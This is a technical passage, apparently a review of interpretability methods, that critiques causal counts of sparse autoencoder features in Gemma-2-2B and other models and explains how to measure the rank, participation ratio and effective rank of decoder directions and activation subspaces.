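A causal threshold can also be based on statistical significance instead of effect size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) sets each feature to zero and tests whether the drop in the output is statistically significant. More data can raise the count under this kind of test, because smaller effects become detectable.

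### Agreement with exact patching

Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against exact patching on 1,000 randomly chosen features of the narrowest SAE. The Spearman rank correlation between the two methods was 0.838 (95 percent confidence interval 0.819 to 0.856). Among the top 5 percent of features by score, it was above 0.95. They also report a "threshold agreement" of 0.98. If this is the share of features that both methods place on the same side of the threshold, it is weak evidence. About 2 percent of features are above the threshold, so a method that put every feature below it would also score about 0.98.

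The scores agreed less well with zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average. These interventions change the activation by different amounts, so there is no single true effect for a score to match. Kramár and colleagues leave both ablations out of their definition because these ablations create activations the model may never produce.

A causal count also needs accurate effect sizes, as well as a correct ranking, because ε is a fixed threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching only as a way of ranking components, and say they have no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and true sizes for connections between components in a small model. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and attribution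 patching overestimated the effects by a factor of about two.

An error that doubled every score would not change Sarkar and Deka's count, because they set ε from the scores, so it would double too. Errors that vary between features or SAE widths would not cancel. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the test error in GPT-2. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patch, which a linear estimate ignores. Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor series. They tested it on ordinary model components and left the extra curvature from an SAE's encoder to future work.

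### KL divergence at the clean run

The gradient also depends on which run is used to compute it. Nanda computes it on the corrupted run (the second prompt, in which a key detail differs) and patches in clean activations. Kramár and colleagues compute it on the clean run and patch in corrupted activations. The clean run is unusable with some output measures.

Sarkar and Deka's exact measurements use KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probability distribution with the patch is from the one without it. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum on the clean run. As Syed and colleagues point out, the gradient there is zero, so every attribution score computed there would also be zero. Sarkar and Deka's scores are not all zero, so they must have computed the gradient at another point or from another measure.

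Attribution patching uses the slope of the divergence to estimate a patch's effect, so the estimate depends on the point where the slope is taken. Let s be the fraction of the patch applied, from 0 for the clean run to 1 for the full patch. Near its minimum, the divergence is approximately cs² for some constant c, so the true effect of the full patch is about c. The slope at s is 2cs, which gives an estimate of 0 at the clean run and about 2c at the full patch.

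| Point where the gradient is computed | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (s = 0) | 0 | c |
| Midpoint (s = 0.5) | c | c |
| Full patch (s = 1) | 2c | c |

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise found that midpoint gradients closely approximated exact patching when the patch replaced a whole activation vector. *SAGE* (2024) uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two runs and so also avoid relying on the clean run alone.

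### One direction with a score of 12ε

A count of causal features would not give a dimension even if the attribution scores were perfectly accurate. Suppose one direction in the residual stream has a total attribution score of 12ε, and an SAE may represent it with any number of features, all with the same decoder direction. Attribution scores are linear, so the features' scores add up to 12ε, provided they all push the output the same way. A feature counts as causal if its score is at least ε.

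| Features sharing the direction equally | Score of each | Causal count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12ε | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3ε | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | ε | 12 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.92ε | 0 | 1 |

The twelve features can share the direction by all being active on the same tokens, each with a twelfth of the activation, or by each being active alone on a twelfth of the tokens. The average scores are the same in both cases. In the last row, no feature counts as causal, although removing all thirteen would have the same effect as removing the single feature in the first row.

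Splitting a feature more finely therefore raises the causal count until each piece's effect falls below ε, at which point the pieces no longer count. A wider SAE can have a higher or lower causal count than a narrow one even when both span the same subspace. If ε were halved, the count would collapse at twenty-five features instead of thirteen.

Exact patching has the same problem, though the numbers differ. If the true effect grows with the square of the activation, as KL divergence does near the clean run, a feature with a third of the activation has a ninth of the effect. Three features active together would each score 1.33ε and all be counted, but four would each score 0.75ε and none would be counted. If only one feature were active at a time, the count could still reach twelve.

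### The width sweep on Gemma-2-2B

Sarkar and Deka measured both counts at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with seven Gemma Scope SAEs, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. They chose SAEs with a similar L0 at every width. They set ε at the 98th percentile of the scores in the narrowest SAE and kept that value for the other six. This fixes the number of features above ε in the narrowest SAE at 2 percent of 16,384, or 328, so only the counts for the other six are measurements.

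| SAE width | Causal count | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.00% |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

Over the same range, the firing count rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the causal count rose 4.35-fold. Sarkar and Deka call the gap between these growth rates the "representational–causal wedge". They interpret the firing count as the layer's capacity to represent things and the causal count as its capacity to affect the output.

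The factor of 4.35 depends heavily on the starting width. From 65,536 features to the widest SAE, the width grew 16-fold and the causal count grew 8.3-fold. The last doubling of the width raised the count by 87 percent, so the count's growth was not slowing at the end of the range.

Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip at 65,536 to feature splitting. The 12ε example shows how this could happen, because a feature that clears the threshold in one SAE can split into several in the next wider one that each fall below it. Sarkar and Deka define causal dimensionality from the derivative of the model's output with respect to the residual stream, so it does not depend on any SAE. The number of features above the threshold halves and then triples as the SAE gets wider, so over that range it cannot be measuring a fixed property of the layer.

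### When L0 drifts

Sarkar and Deka also ran the sweep on the standard Gemma Scope SAEs, whose L0 changes with width. The causal counts they list are 328, 407, 731, 4,516, 13,960 and 28,801. The last, which far exceeds d, is 88 times the first, although the width grew only 64-fold. (They describe this sweep as having a dip at 65,536 too, but the six numbers they print for the seven widths rise throughout.)

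They treat these results as an artefact of L0. When more features are active on each token, they argue, the scores of individual features go up and more of them clear ε. Some arithmetic makes the connection clearer. If inactive features score zero, a feature's average score is the share of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by its average score on those tokens. Adding this up over all the features gives

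total score = L0 × average score of an active feature

Each feature in the causal count contributes at least ε to this total, so the count cannot exceed the total divided by ε. For example, with an L0 of 80 and an average active score of 20ε, at most 1,600 features can be counted, however wide the SAE is. If L0 doubles and the average score stays the same, the maximum doubles too.

Matching L0 therefore removes a source of growth, and the matched sweep is the better comparison between widths. But the ceiling in this argument comes from L0 and the scores, not the dimension d. Sarkar and Deka describe the matched counts as bounded by d throughout. The counts are below 2,304 at the seven widths tested, but matching L0 does not guarantee this.

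There is also no neutral L0 at which to match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features together, because mixing gave a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the true features (4.88). With an L0 of 18, it also mixed features, though many were still correct. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

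Mixing can raise a causal count. If one concept strongly affects the output and an SAE adds a little of its direction to forty other features, all forty gain some of its attribution score, and some may exceed ε only for that reason. The best L0 may also differ between widths, so SAEs matched for L0 may not separate features equally well.

### The saturating fit

To estimate where the causal count would level off, Sarkar and Deka fitted the curve

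count = κ̂ × (1 − e^(−m/m₀))

where m is the SAE width, m₀ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and κ̂ is the level it approaches. They left out the three narrowest SAEs because of the dip and fitted the remaining four points, which gave κ̂ ≈ 1,990 and m₀ ≈ 881,000. They take κ̂, which is 86 percent of d, as an estimate of the layer's causal dimensionality, and they support this with a proposition that the sweep is a consistent estimator.

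Four points give little evidence about a plateau that none of them has reached. A straight line, which has no plateau and also has two parameters, fits these points better. The line in the table is the ordinary least-squares fit, about 289 plus 1,045 for every million features.

| SAE width | Causal count | Saturating curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 | 426 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 | 563 |
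| 524,288 | 763 | 893 | 837 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 | 1,385 |

The sum of squared errors is about 85,000 for the curve and 24,000 for the line. If the line continued, the causal count would pass 2,304 at a width of about 1.9 million. This extrapolation has as little support as the plateau, so it isn't a forecast, but the data don't favour a limit near d over no limit at all.

Sarkar and Deka's intervals for κ̂ are consistent with this, since both extend far above the limit of 2,304. The standard 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 4,225. The bootstrap interval, obtained by refitting the curve to random resamples of the four points, runs from 545 to 5,130.

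They respond that the robust result is the ratio of κ̂ to d, which stays between 0.77 and 0.86 across the curves they tried. But d is a known constant, so dividing by it doesn't remove uncertainty, and the bootstrap interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.2. Similar curves fitted to the same few points agree, so the choice among them matters little, but their agreement doesn't make the plateau more certain. They also report a participation ratio of about 280 as a lower bound.

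### Percentile thresholds

Sarkar and Deka set ε once for the width sweep. For comparisons between models and layers, they set it again for each SAE, at the 98th percentile of that SAE's own scores. A percentile threshold fixes the count in advance. If a share q of an SAE's m features lies above the threshold, the count is qm regardless of the model, and it exceeds d whenever m exceeds d/q.

For Gemma-2-2B with a q of 2 percent, d/q is 115,200. If the threshold were set separately for each SAE, the SAE with 131,072 features would have a causal count of 2,621, which exceeds the dimension of the residual stream, and the widest SAE would have a causal count of 20,972. The counts that Sarkar and Deka report for other models follow the same formula.

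| Model | d | SAE width m | Share q | Causal count | d/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 2% | 328 | 115,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 2% | 2,622 | 204,800 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 65,536 | 2% | 1,311 | 51,200 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 32,768 | 2% | 656 | 25,600 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 32,768 | 5% | 1,639 | 10,240 |

The last three counts exceed d. (The Llama and Pythia-410M SAEs take the output of an MLP layer as input, but that output has as many entries as the residual stream.) L0 drift cannot explain these cases, because each involves a single SAE. At a fixed percentile, any SAE that is wide enough for its model will produce a count above d.

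The Pythia-70M counts come from a test on sentences about subject–verb agreement, for which earlier work had identified 56 relevant features. The top 2 percent of features by score included 43 of them, and the top 5 percent included 55. The threshold fell to zero by the 92nd percentile, so at most 8 percent of the features had a nonzero score. On general text, the same method recovered only 4 percent of the 56. The set of features that count as causal therefore depends strongly on the text, even when the percentile fixes its size.

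Percentile calibration also explains why some causal counts are identical. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B both have a causal count of 328 at a width of 16,384, and so do all eight layers that Sarkar and Deka tested in the smaller model. They acknowledge that the calibration forces these counts and base their claim on the similar shape of the score distributions. The threshold fell by a factor of 20 between layer 1 and layer 23. With one fixed threshold, the late layers would therefore have lower counts than the early ones, although Sarkar and Deka warn in a caption of overcounting in late layers.

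The share of firing features that are "inert", meaning they fail the causal test, is similarly fixed at 1 − q/f, where f is the share of features that fire. With q at 2 percent, and f at 97.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 93.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives the reported 97.95 and 97.86 percent. In their summary of the paper and a companion, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Layers* (2026), Sarkar and Deka write that 97.9 percent of firing features have no measurable effect on the output. With the same scores and a threshold at the 90th percentile, about 90 percent of firing features would have counted as inert.

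### A failed threshold test

If the slow growth of the causal count were a stable property of the model, it would also appear at other thresholds. Before running the test, Sarkar and Deka set the criterion that the count had to grow less than tenfold from the narrowest SAE to the widest at four or more of five thresholds.

| Threshold | Growth in causal count |
|---|---|
| 0.1ε | 21.42× |
| 0.3ε | 12.26× |
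| ε | 4.35× |
| 3ε | 3.10× |
| 10ε | 4.43× |

Three cases passed, but Sarkar and Deka report the test as a failure. They argue that the main result still holds at ε and above, and that the scores no longer separate signal from noise at the two lower thresholds. They may be right, but the scores alone have no obvious cutoff. At 0.1ε, the causal count grew faster than the firing count, so the difference in growth rates is reversed.

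An appendix to the same paper describes a sweep over five thresholds from ε/4 to 4ε, in which growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.7 times. The appendix calls this a 64-fold range, but the listed thresholds cover a 16-fold range. These results are hard to reconcile with the main text, which reports growth of 21 times at 0.1ε and 12 times at 0.3ε. For both sweeps to be right, growth would have to fall from 21 times at 0.1ε to below 5 at 0.25ε, then rise back to 12 at 0.3ε.

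### Random encoders and planted directions

Sarkar and Deka also replaced parts of the narrowest SAE to see what affects the causal count. The count fell from 328 to 225 with a random decoder, and to 170 when they shuffled the trained decoder directions among the features. It rose to 3,040, again more than 2,304, when they kept the trained decoder and used a random encoder. Nearly every feature was active at some point with the random encoder, and Sarkar and Deka conclude that the trained encoder mainly suppresses features.

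The random encoder left all 16,384 decoder directions, and therefore their span, unchanged. The count rose more than ninefold because the activation values changed. The shuffled decoder also contained the same directions as the original, but it roughly halved the count.

As a last control, Sarkar and Deka tested whether the features with high scores point in the right directions. They built artificial activations in 64 dimensions from 500 features, 50 of which affected the output. They trained 24 SAEs on these activations, at eight widths with three random seeds each, and compared the decoder directions of the high-scoring features with the 50 planted ones. They recovered none of the 50 in any run at cosine similarity cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They conclude that attribution patching measures the effect of activation patterns and does not find a basis of causal directions.

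Zero matches is fewer than chance would normally produce. In 64 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity above 0.3 about 0.8 percent of the time. If ten features with random directions had passed the threshold, about four of their 500 pairings with planted directions would have counted as matches. Either almost no features passed in these runs, or something else in the setup prevented matches, so the result may reflect the artificial model more than attribution patching. It does not support treating the features in a causal count as independent directions.

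## Measuring the dimension spanned by a set of decoder directions

Whether the counted features are linearly independent depends only on their decoder directions, so it can be settled by computing the rank of the matrix of those directions. Sarkar and Deka do not report this rank for their 328 or 1,427 causal features. They needed the decoder directions to test whether feature splitting caused the dip at 65,536 features, but they had not saved those weights during the run, so they compared attribution scores instead. The Gemma Scope weights are public, so anyone with the list of selected features could compute the rank in a few seconds.

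### From directions to a spectrum

The measurement has five steps:

1. Put the n selected decoder directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, which has d rows and n columns. Don't subtract their average, as PCA does, because this can remove a dimension from the span.
2. Divide each column by its length. The span stays the same, but long columns would otherwise dominate the measures described below.
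3. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of D.
4. Choose a tolerance and count the singular values above it. This count is the numerical rank.
5. Report the numerical rank, the tolerance and the full list of singular values.

The SVD factors D into three matrices, USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, one for each column of U. The first column of U is the axis along which the n directions have the largest total squared component, s₁². The second column is the axis perpendicular to the first with the largest total, s₂², and so on. Since every direction has length one, the squared singular values add up to n.

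The squares of the non-zero singular values are the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix DᵀD, the n-by-n table of cosine similarities between the directions. For the twelve evenly spaced months, two singular values are √6, about 2.45, and the rest are zero. The columns of U with non-zero singular values are an orthonormal basis for the span, so they can be used to project onto it.

### Noise and the choice of tolerance

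The exact rank is the number of non-zero singular values, but it is almost uninformative for a trained SAE. Training leaves a small error in each decoder direction, and n vectors with independent random errors are linearly independent with probability one if n is at most d. The exact rank of the 1,427 causal features is therefore almost certainly 1,427, even if they are all slight variations on fifty directions. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) give the sensitivity of the smallest non-zero singular value to noise as one reason for wanting a different measure.

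Suppose each of the twelve month directions has a random error of length 0.1 in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. The errors are nearly perpendicular to the plane and to each other, so the exact rank rises from 2 to 12. Two of the singular values are about 2.44 and the other ten are about 0.10, so any tolerance between 0.11 and 2.4 gives a numerical rank of 2.

Default software settings would miss this. The Python library cr.nimble multiplies the largest singular value by the machine precision and by the larger dimension of the matrix. In single precision, this gives a tolerance of about 0.0007 for the noisy months, and a rank of 12. Such a tolerance removes rounding errors but not training errors. (The library also calls the resulting count the "effective rank", a term that most papers use for a different measure.)

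Weyl's inequality helps in choosing a better tolerance. If E is the matrix of errors, adding E to the matrix of error-free directions changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of E. With a tolerance at least that large, errors alone can't raise the numerical rank above the true rank. The angles between matching features in two training runs give a rough idea of the size of E. If the singular values fall smoothly, with no gap, the numerical rank depends heavily on the tolerance, so the full spectrum should accompany the rank.

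### Stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank

Three other measures summarise the spectrum without a tolerance. Let λᵢ = sᵢ² be the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, and let pᵢ = λᵢ/n be each eigenvalue's share of the total. The measures are

stable rank = Σλᵢ / λ₁

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures equal r. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, all three are lower than the rank and can be fractional. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) describes the stable rank as a continuous measure of rank.

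Roy and Vetterli define the effective rank using shares of the singular values, sᵢ/Σs, instead of the eigenvalue shares pᵢ. Applying their definition to the Gram matrix gives the eigenvalue version, since the singular values of a Gram matrix are its eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the decoder matrix, and squaring makes large values more dominant, so the eigenvalue version is never higher than the singular-value version. A reported effective rank is ambiguous unless the spectrum is named.

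The participation ratio can't exceed the rank. To prove this, let r be the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σaᵢbᵢ)² ≤ Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ² for any two lists of r numbers. Taking aᵢ = λᵢ and bᵢ = 1 gives

(Σλᵢ)² ≤ r · Σλᵢ²

and dividing by Σλᵢ² gives a participation ratio of at most r. The two are equal only if all the non-zero eigenvalues are the same.

All the eigenvalue measures fit into one order, because each is the reciprocal of an average share. The average weights each share pᵢ by pᵢ itself. The harmonic average gives the rank, the geometric average gives the effective rank, the arithmetic average gives the participation ratio, and the maximum gives the stable rank. These averages always increase in that order, so their reciprocals decrease:

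stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ rank

The logarithms of these four measures are the Rényi entropies of the shares, with orders infinity, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues. The singular-value version of the effective rank lies between the eigenvalue version and the rank.

### Nine copies and one perpendicular direction

Suppose an SAE has nine features with the same decoder direction and a tenth that is perpendicular to them. The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the singular values are 3 and 1.

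| Measure | All ten directions | One copy of each |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 2 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.38 | 2 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 1.75 | 2 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |

Duplicates therefore raise the feature count and lower the soft measures. With 99 copies instead of nine, the participation ratio falls to 1.02, although the directions still span the same plane. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole. One copy of each direction has a stable rank of 2, and adding the other eight copies of the duplicated direction reduces it to 1.11. A low participation ratio may mean that the features span few dimensions or that training has split one direction many times.

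Duplicates can also distort the numerical rank if the tolerance is a fraction of the largest singular value. With 400 copies of one direction, the largest singular value is 20, and a single perpendicular feature has a singular value of 1. A tolerance of 10 percent of the largest would be 2, which would discard the perpendicular feature.

It makes sense to remove duplicates before computing the soft measures if the goal is to find which directions the features can write to, because the number of copies reflects how training divided the dictionary and doesn't affect those directions. The copies should stay in if the goal is to measure how the SAE distributes its features over the span.

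A simple way to remove near-duplicate features is to go through them in order and keep each one only if its absolute cosine similarity to every feature already kept is below a limit. The limit should be close to 1. At 0.7, the method can discard a direction with 51 percent of its squared length perpendicular to the similar feature already kept, and the span may lose a dimension. At 0.99, the perpendicular part is at most 2 percent of the squared length.

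### What random directions would score

Even a set with no redundancy has a participation ratio below its rank, so the measure needs a baseline. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of a Gram matrix equals the sum of its squared entries. These are n ones on the diagonal and n(n − 1) squared cosines elsewhere. If c is the average squared cosine between two different directions,

participation ratio = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

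Squaring the cosines matters because positive and negative values cancel in an unsquared average, which can be near zero even when the rank is low. Each month direction has an average cosine of −0.09 with the other eleven, but the average squared cosine is 0.45, which gives the correct participation ratio of 2. Sarkar and Deka found no difference between causal features and matched controls in average cosine similarity to other decoder directions, but they did not square the cosines.

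For random unit vectors in d dimensions, c is 1/d on average, since the squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1. The participation ratio of n random directions is therefore about

n / (1 + (n − 1)/d)

The table applies this to Sarkar and Deka's counts, with d = 2,304. The effective and stable ranks come from standard approximations for large random matrices.

| Random directions | Rank | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
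|---|---|---|---|---|
| 328 | 328 | 305 | 287 | 173 |
| 1,427 | 1,427 | 1,047 | 881 | 447 |
| 28,801 | 2,304 | 2,214 | 2,133 | 1,400 |

If the 1,427 causal features had a participation ratio of 881, they would be as spread out as random directions, which have the same ratio but span 1,427 dimensions. A ratio of 100 would mean that they are much more concentrated. A second useful baseline is a random selection of 1,427 other features from the same SAE, because a trained dictionary may be concentrated as a whole. If the causal features scored no lower than this selection, their concentration would be unrelated to their effect on the output.

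The same bias affects the participation ratio of covariance eigenvalues when it is computed from a small sample of activations. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) develops a correction.

### Unstable features across 96 training runs

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often learn different features. If the features differ but span the same subspace, the subspace is the more reliable description of the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and the runs differed only in their starting weights.

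A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Features that reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs were "stable", and those that reappeared in at most 5 percent were "unstable". About half the features were stable, and 8 to 10 percent (roughly 1,300 to 1,600) were unstable.

Effective rank tends to rise with the number of directions, and the stable group is several times larger than the unstable one, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size. They took four sets of features from each SAE, using both 5 percent and 1 percent cutoffs. From each larger set, they drew 50 random subsets the size of the smallest set and averaged their effective ranks, which they computed from singular values.

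| Share of other runs in which the features reappear | Effective rank ÷ d | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable features are 20 to 27 percent more concentrated than the stable ones. But their effective rank is still more than half of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so they are "lower-rank" only relative to the stable features. The stable features can still span the whole residual stream with a ratio of 0.81, since 768 random directions in 768 dimensions span the whole space but have an effective rank of only about 0.80d by the random-matrix approximation.

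To find out whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same subspace, Gerasimov and colleagues used cross-seed projection. They took the top r columns of U from one run, projected the corresponding features of another run onto them, and measured the share of squared length that remained:

share captured = ‖P_a X_b‖² / ‖X_b‖²

Here P_a is the projection from run a, X_b is the matrix of directions from run b, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For both stable and unstable features, the result was close to the share that run b's own top r columns captured. A random subspace of r dimensions captures r/d of the squared length on average, or half when r is 384, so the agreement is most informative when r is small.

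They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone. The classifier did about as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on, which again suggests that the unstable directions come from a shared region.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial activations to test whether a low-dimensional subspace is enough to cause instability. They created 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 confined to a plane, so that those 20 had rank 2. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly in every run. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than chance would predict.

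However, the SAEs must have recovered the plane imperfectly. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 about 25 percent of the time. If each SAE had placed 20 scattered directions in the plane, nearly every one would have had a match in every other run. The low reappearance rate suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane, or that only a few represented it. Gerasimov and colleagues present the test as evidence for one possible mechanism and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

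The sparsity rule also affected feature stability. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, fewer than 1 percent of the features were unstable, compared with about 10 percent for TopK at a similar L0. The L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### The subspace of dense features

Some features are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have long suspected that they are artefacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. It found that these dense features tend to come in pairs, one for each direction along a line. The two features in a pair have nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors.

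Two features with nearly opposite decoder directions add two to the feature count but only about one to the dimension. If the cosine similarity of the directions is −0.95, the singular values are 1.40 and 0.22, so a tolerance of 0.3 gives a numerical rank of 1. The SVD needs no adjustment for such pairs because reversing a direction does not change the singular values.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the subspace spanned by the dense features comes from the model's activations or from SAE training. They removed that subspace from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. If the ordinary features were paired less often than the dense ones,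 the control removed at least as many dimensions, so the number of dimensions removed is unlikely to explain the difference.

They used principal angles to compare layers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB. The angles are all 0 degrees if the subspaces are identical and all 90 degrees if they are perpendicular.

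For features active on more than 20 percent of tokens, the median angle was small between any two of layers 0 to 4, and also between any two of layers 10 to 22. The last few layers differed sharply from the earlier ones. For 100 randomly chosen ordinary features per layer, the median was close to 90 degrees for every pair of layers. The dense subspace therefore stays similar across many consecutive layers. Comparing feature counts between layers would not have shown this, since equal counts can come from different subspaces.

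### Basis counts for steering vectors

Even a count of vectors that researchers call a "basis" can depend on the size of the SAE. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They recorded activations of Qwen2.5-7B on unsafe and safe responses, subtracted the nearest safe activation from each unsafe one, and trained small SAEs on the differences. They used language models as judges to select decoder directions with distinct, recognisable effects. For comparison, they applied the same selection to the top singular vectors of the differences, trying each with both signs.

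| SAE features or singular vectors | Selected from the SAE | Selected from the SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 18 | 7 |
| 128 | 33 | 11 |

The data were the same in every row, but the SAE count rose almost fivefold as the SAE grew. The additional directions represented finer concepts, such as denial-of-service attacks and malware. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that their basis vectors are linearly independent, so 33 is an upper limit on the dimension of the subspace spanned by the selected set.

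The SVD count isn't a dimension either, because it depends on what the judges found recognisable. It fell from 8 to 7 when the number of singular vectors doubled from 32 to 64, even though the larger set contained all of the smaller one. The judging must account for that drop, and may account for other small differences in the table, but it is unlikely to account for the gap between 33 and 11.

### Features that cancel outside a shared direction

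Decoder directions can also span many more dimensions than the features jointly reconstruct. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found this in the features that reconstruct the first principal component of the activations. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, that component accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance, because a few coordinates take extremely large values on certain tokens.

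One feature could represent this direction, but the TopK SAEs used 38 to 106 features in each model, and a different set in each training run. Delisle and Tan call these features "tiles". Most of a typical tile's length lies outside the principal component, and the parts outside can cancel when several tiles are active together. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) span a plane, but if both always have an activation of 1, their sum is always (1.2, 0), which lies on the horizontal axis.

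To test this explanation, they removed only the part of each important feature's contribution that lay outside the principal component. In four models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature. This result would be expected if those parts normally cancel, but it doesn't measure the cancellation directly.

The number of tiles depends on the SAE's starting weights. In GPT-2, the median was 65 with random starting weights and 64 in SAEs twice as wide. When Delisle and Tan started one feature's decoder along the principal component, the median fell to one, but reconstruction elsewhere got somewhat worse. All three cases used the same model and principal component.

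Removing duplicates would not reduce 65 tiles to one, because their decoder directions differ and could have a numerical rank in the dozens. The rank of the decoder directions is an upper limit on the dimension of what the features reconstruct, apart from the SAE's constant vector. Finding the actual dimension also requires the features' activation values.

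## Measuring the dimension that activations occupy

The same decoder directions can describe data that fill their span evenly or data that lie almost entirely along one line. When January and July made up 90 percent of the tokens in the earlier month example, the decoder still spanned a plane, but 94 percent of the variance lay along one axis, and the participation ratio of the covariance was 1.13.

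### Projecting activations onto the span

The measurement has five steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the selected decoder directions and choose a tolerance, as for the numerical rank. The r columns of U whose singular values exceed the tolerance form a matrix Q, an orthonormal basis of the span.
2. Run the model on a body of text, record the activation x at each token, and subtract the average activation x̄.
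3. Project each centred activation onto the basis: y = Qᵀ(x − x̄). This gives r numbers per token.
4. Compute the covariance matrix C of these numbers. If Σ is the covariance of the full activations, C = QᵀΣQ.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of C and their participation ratio, which is at most r.

The result should come with the share of the total variance that lies in the subspace, because a subspace can have a participation ratio of 100 and hold only 1 percent of the variance. This share is tr(C)/tr(Σ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

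A span has many orthonormal bases, but the choice between them doesn't affect the result. Any other orthonormal basis of the same span can be written as QR, where R is an r-by-r orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The new covariance is RᵀCR. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

(RᵀCR)(Rᵀv) = RᵀCv = λRᵀv

so Rᵀv is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. Every measure computed from the eigenvalues therefore stays the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, gives the participation ratio in the equivalent form tr(C)²/tr(C²). This form needs no eigenvalues, because tr(C²) is the sum of the squared entries of C.

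The proof requires R to be orthogonal, so the decoder directions can't replace Q. Suppose the data vary equally in both directions of a plane, and an SAE has nine features along one axis and one along the other. The correct participation ratio is 2. Using the data's inner products with the ten decoder directions as coordinates would count the first axis nine times and give 1.22.

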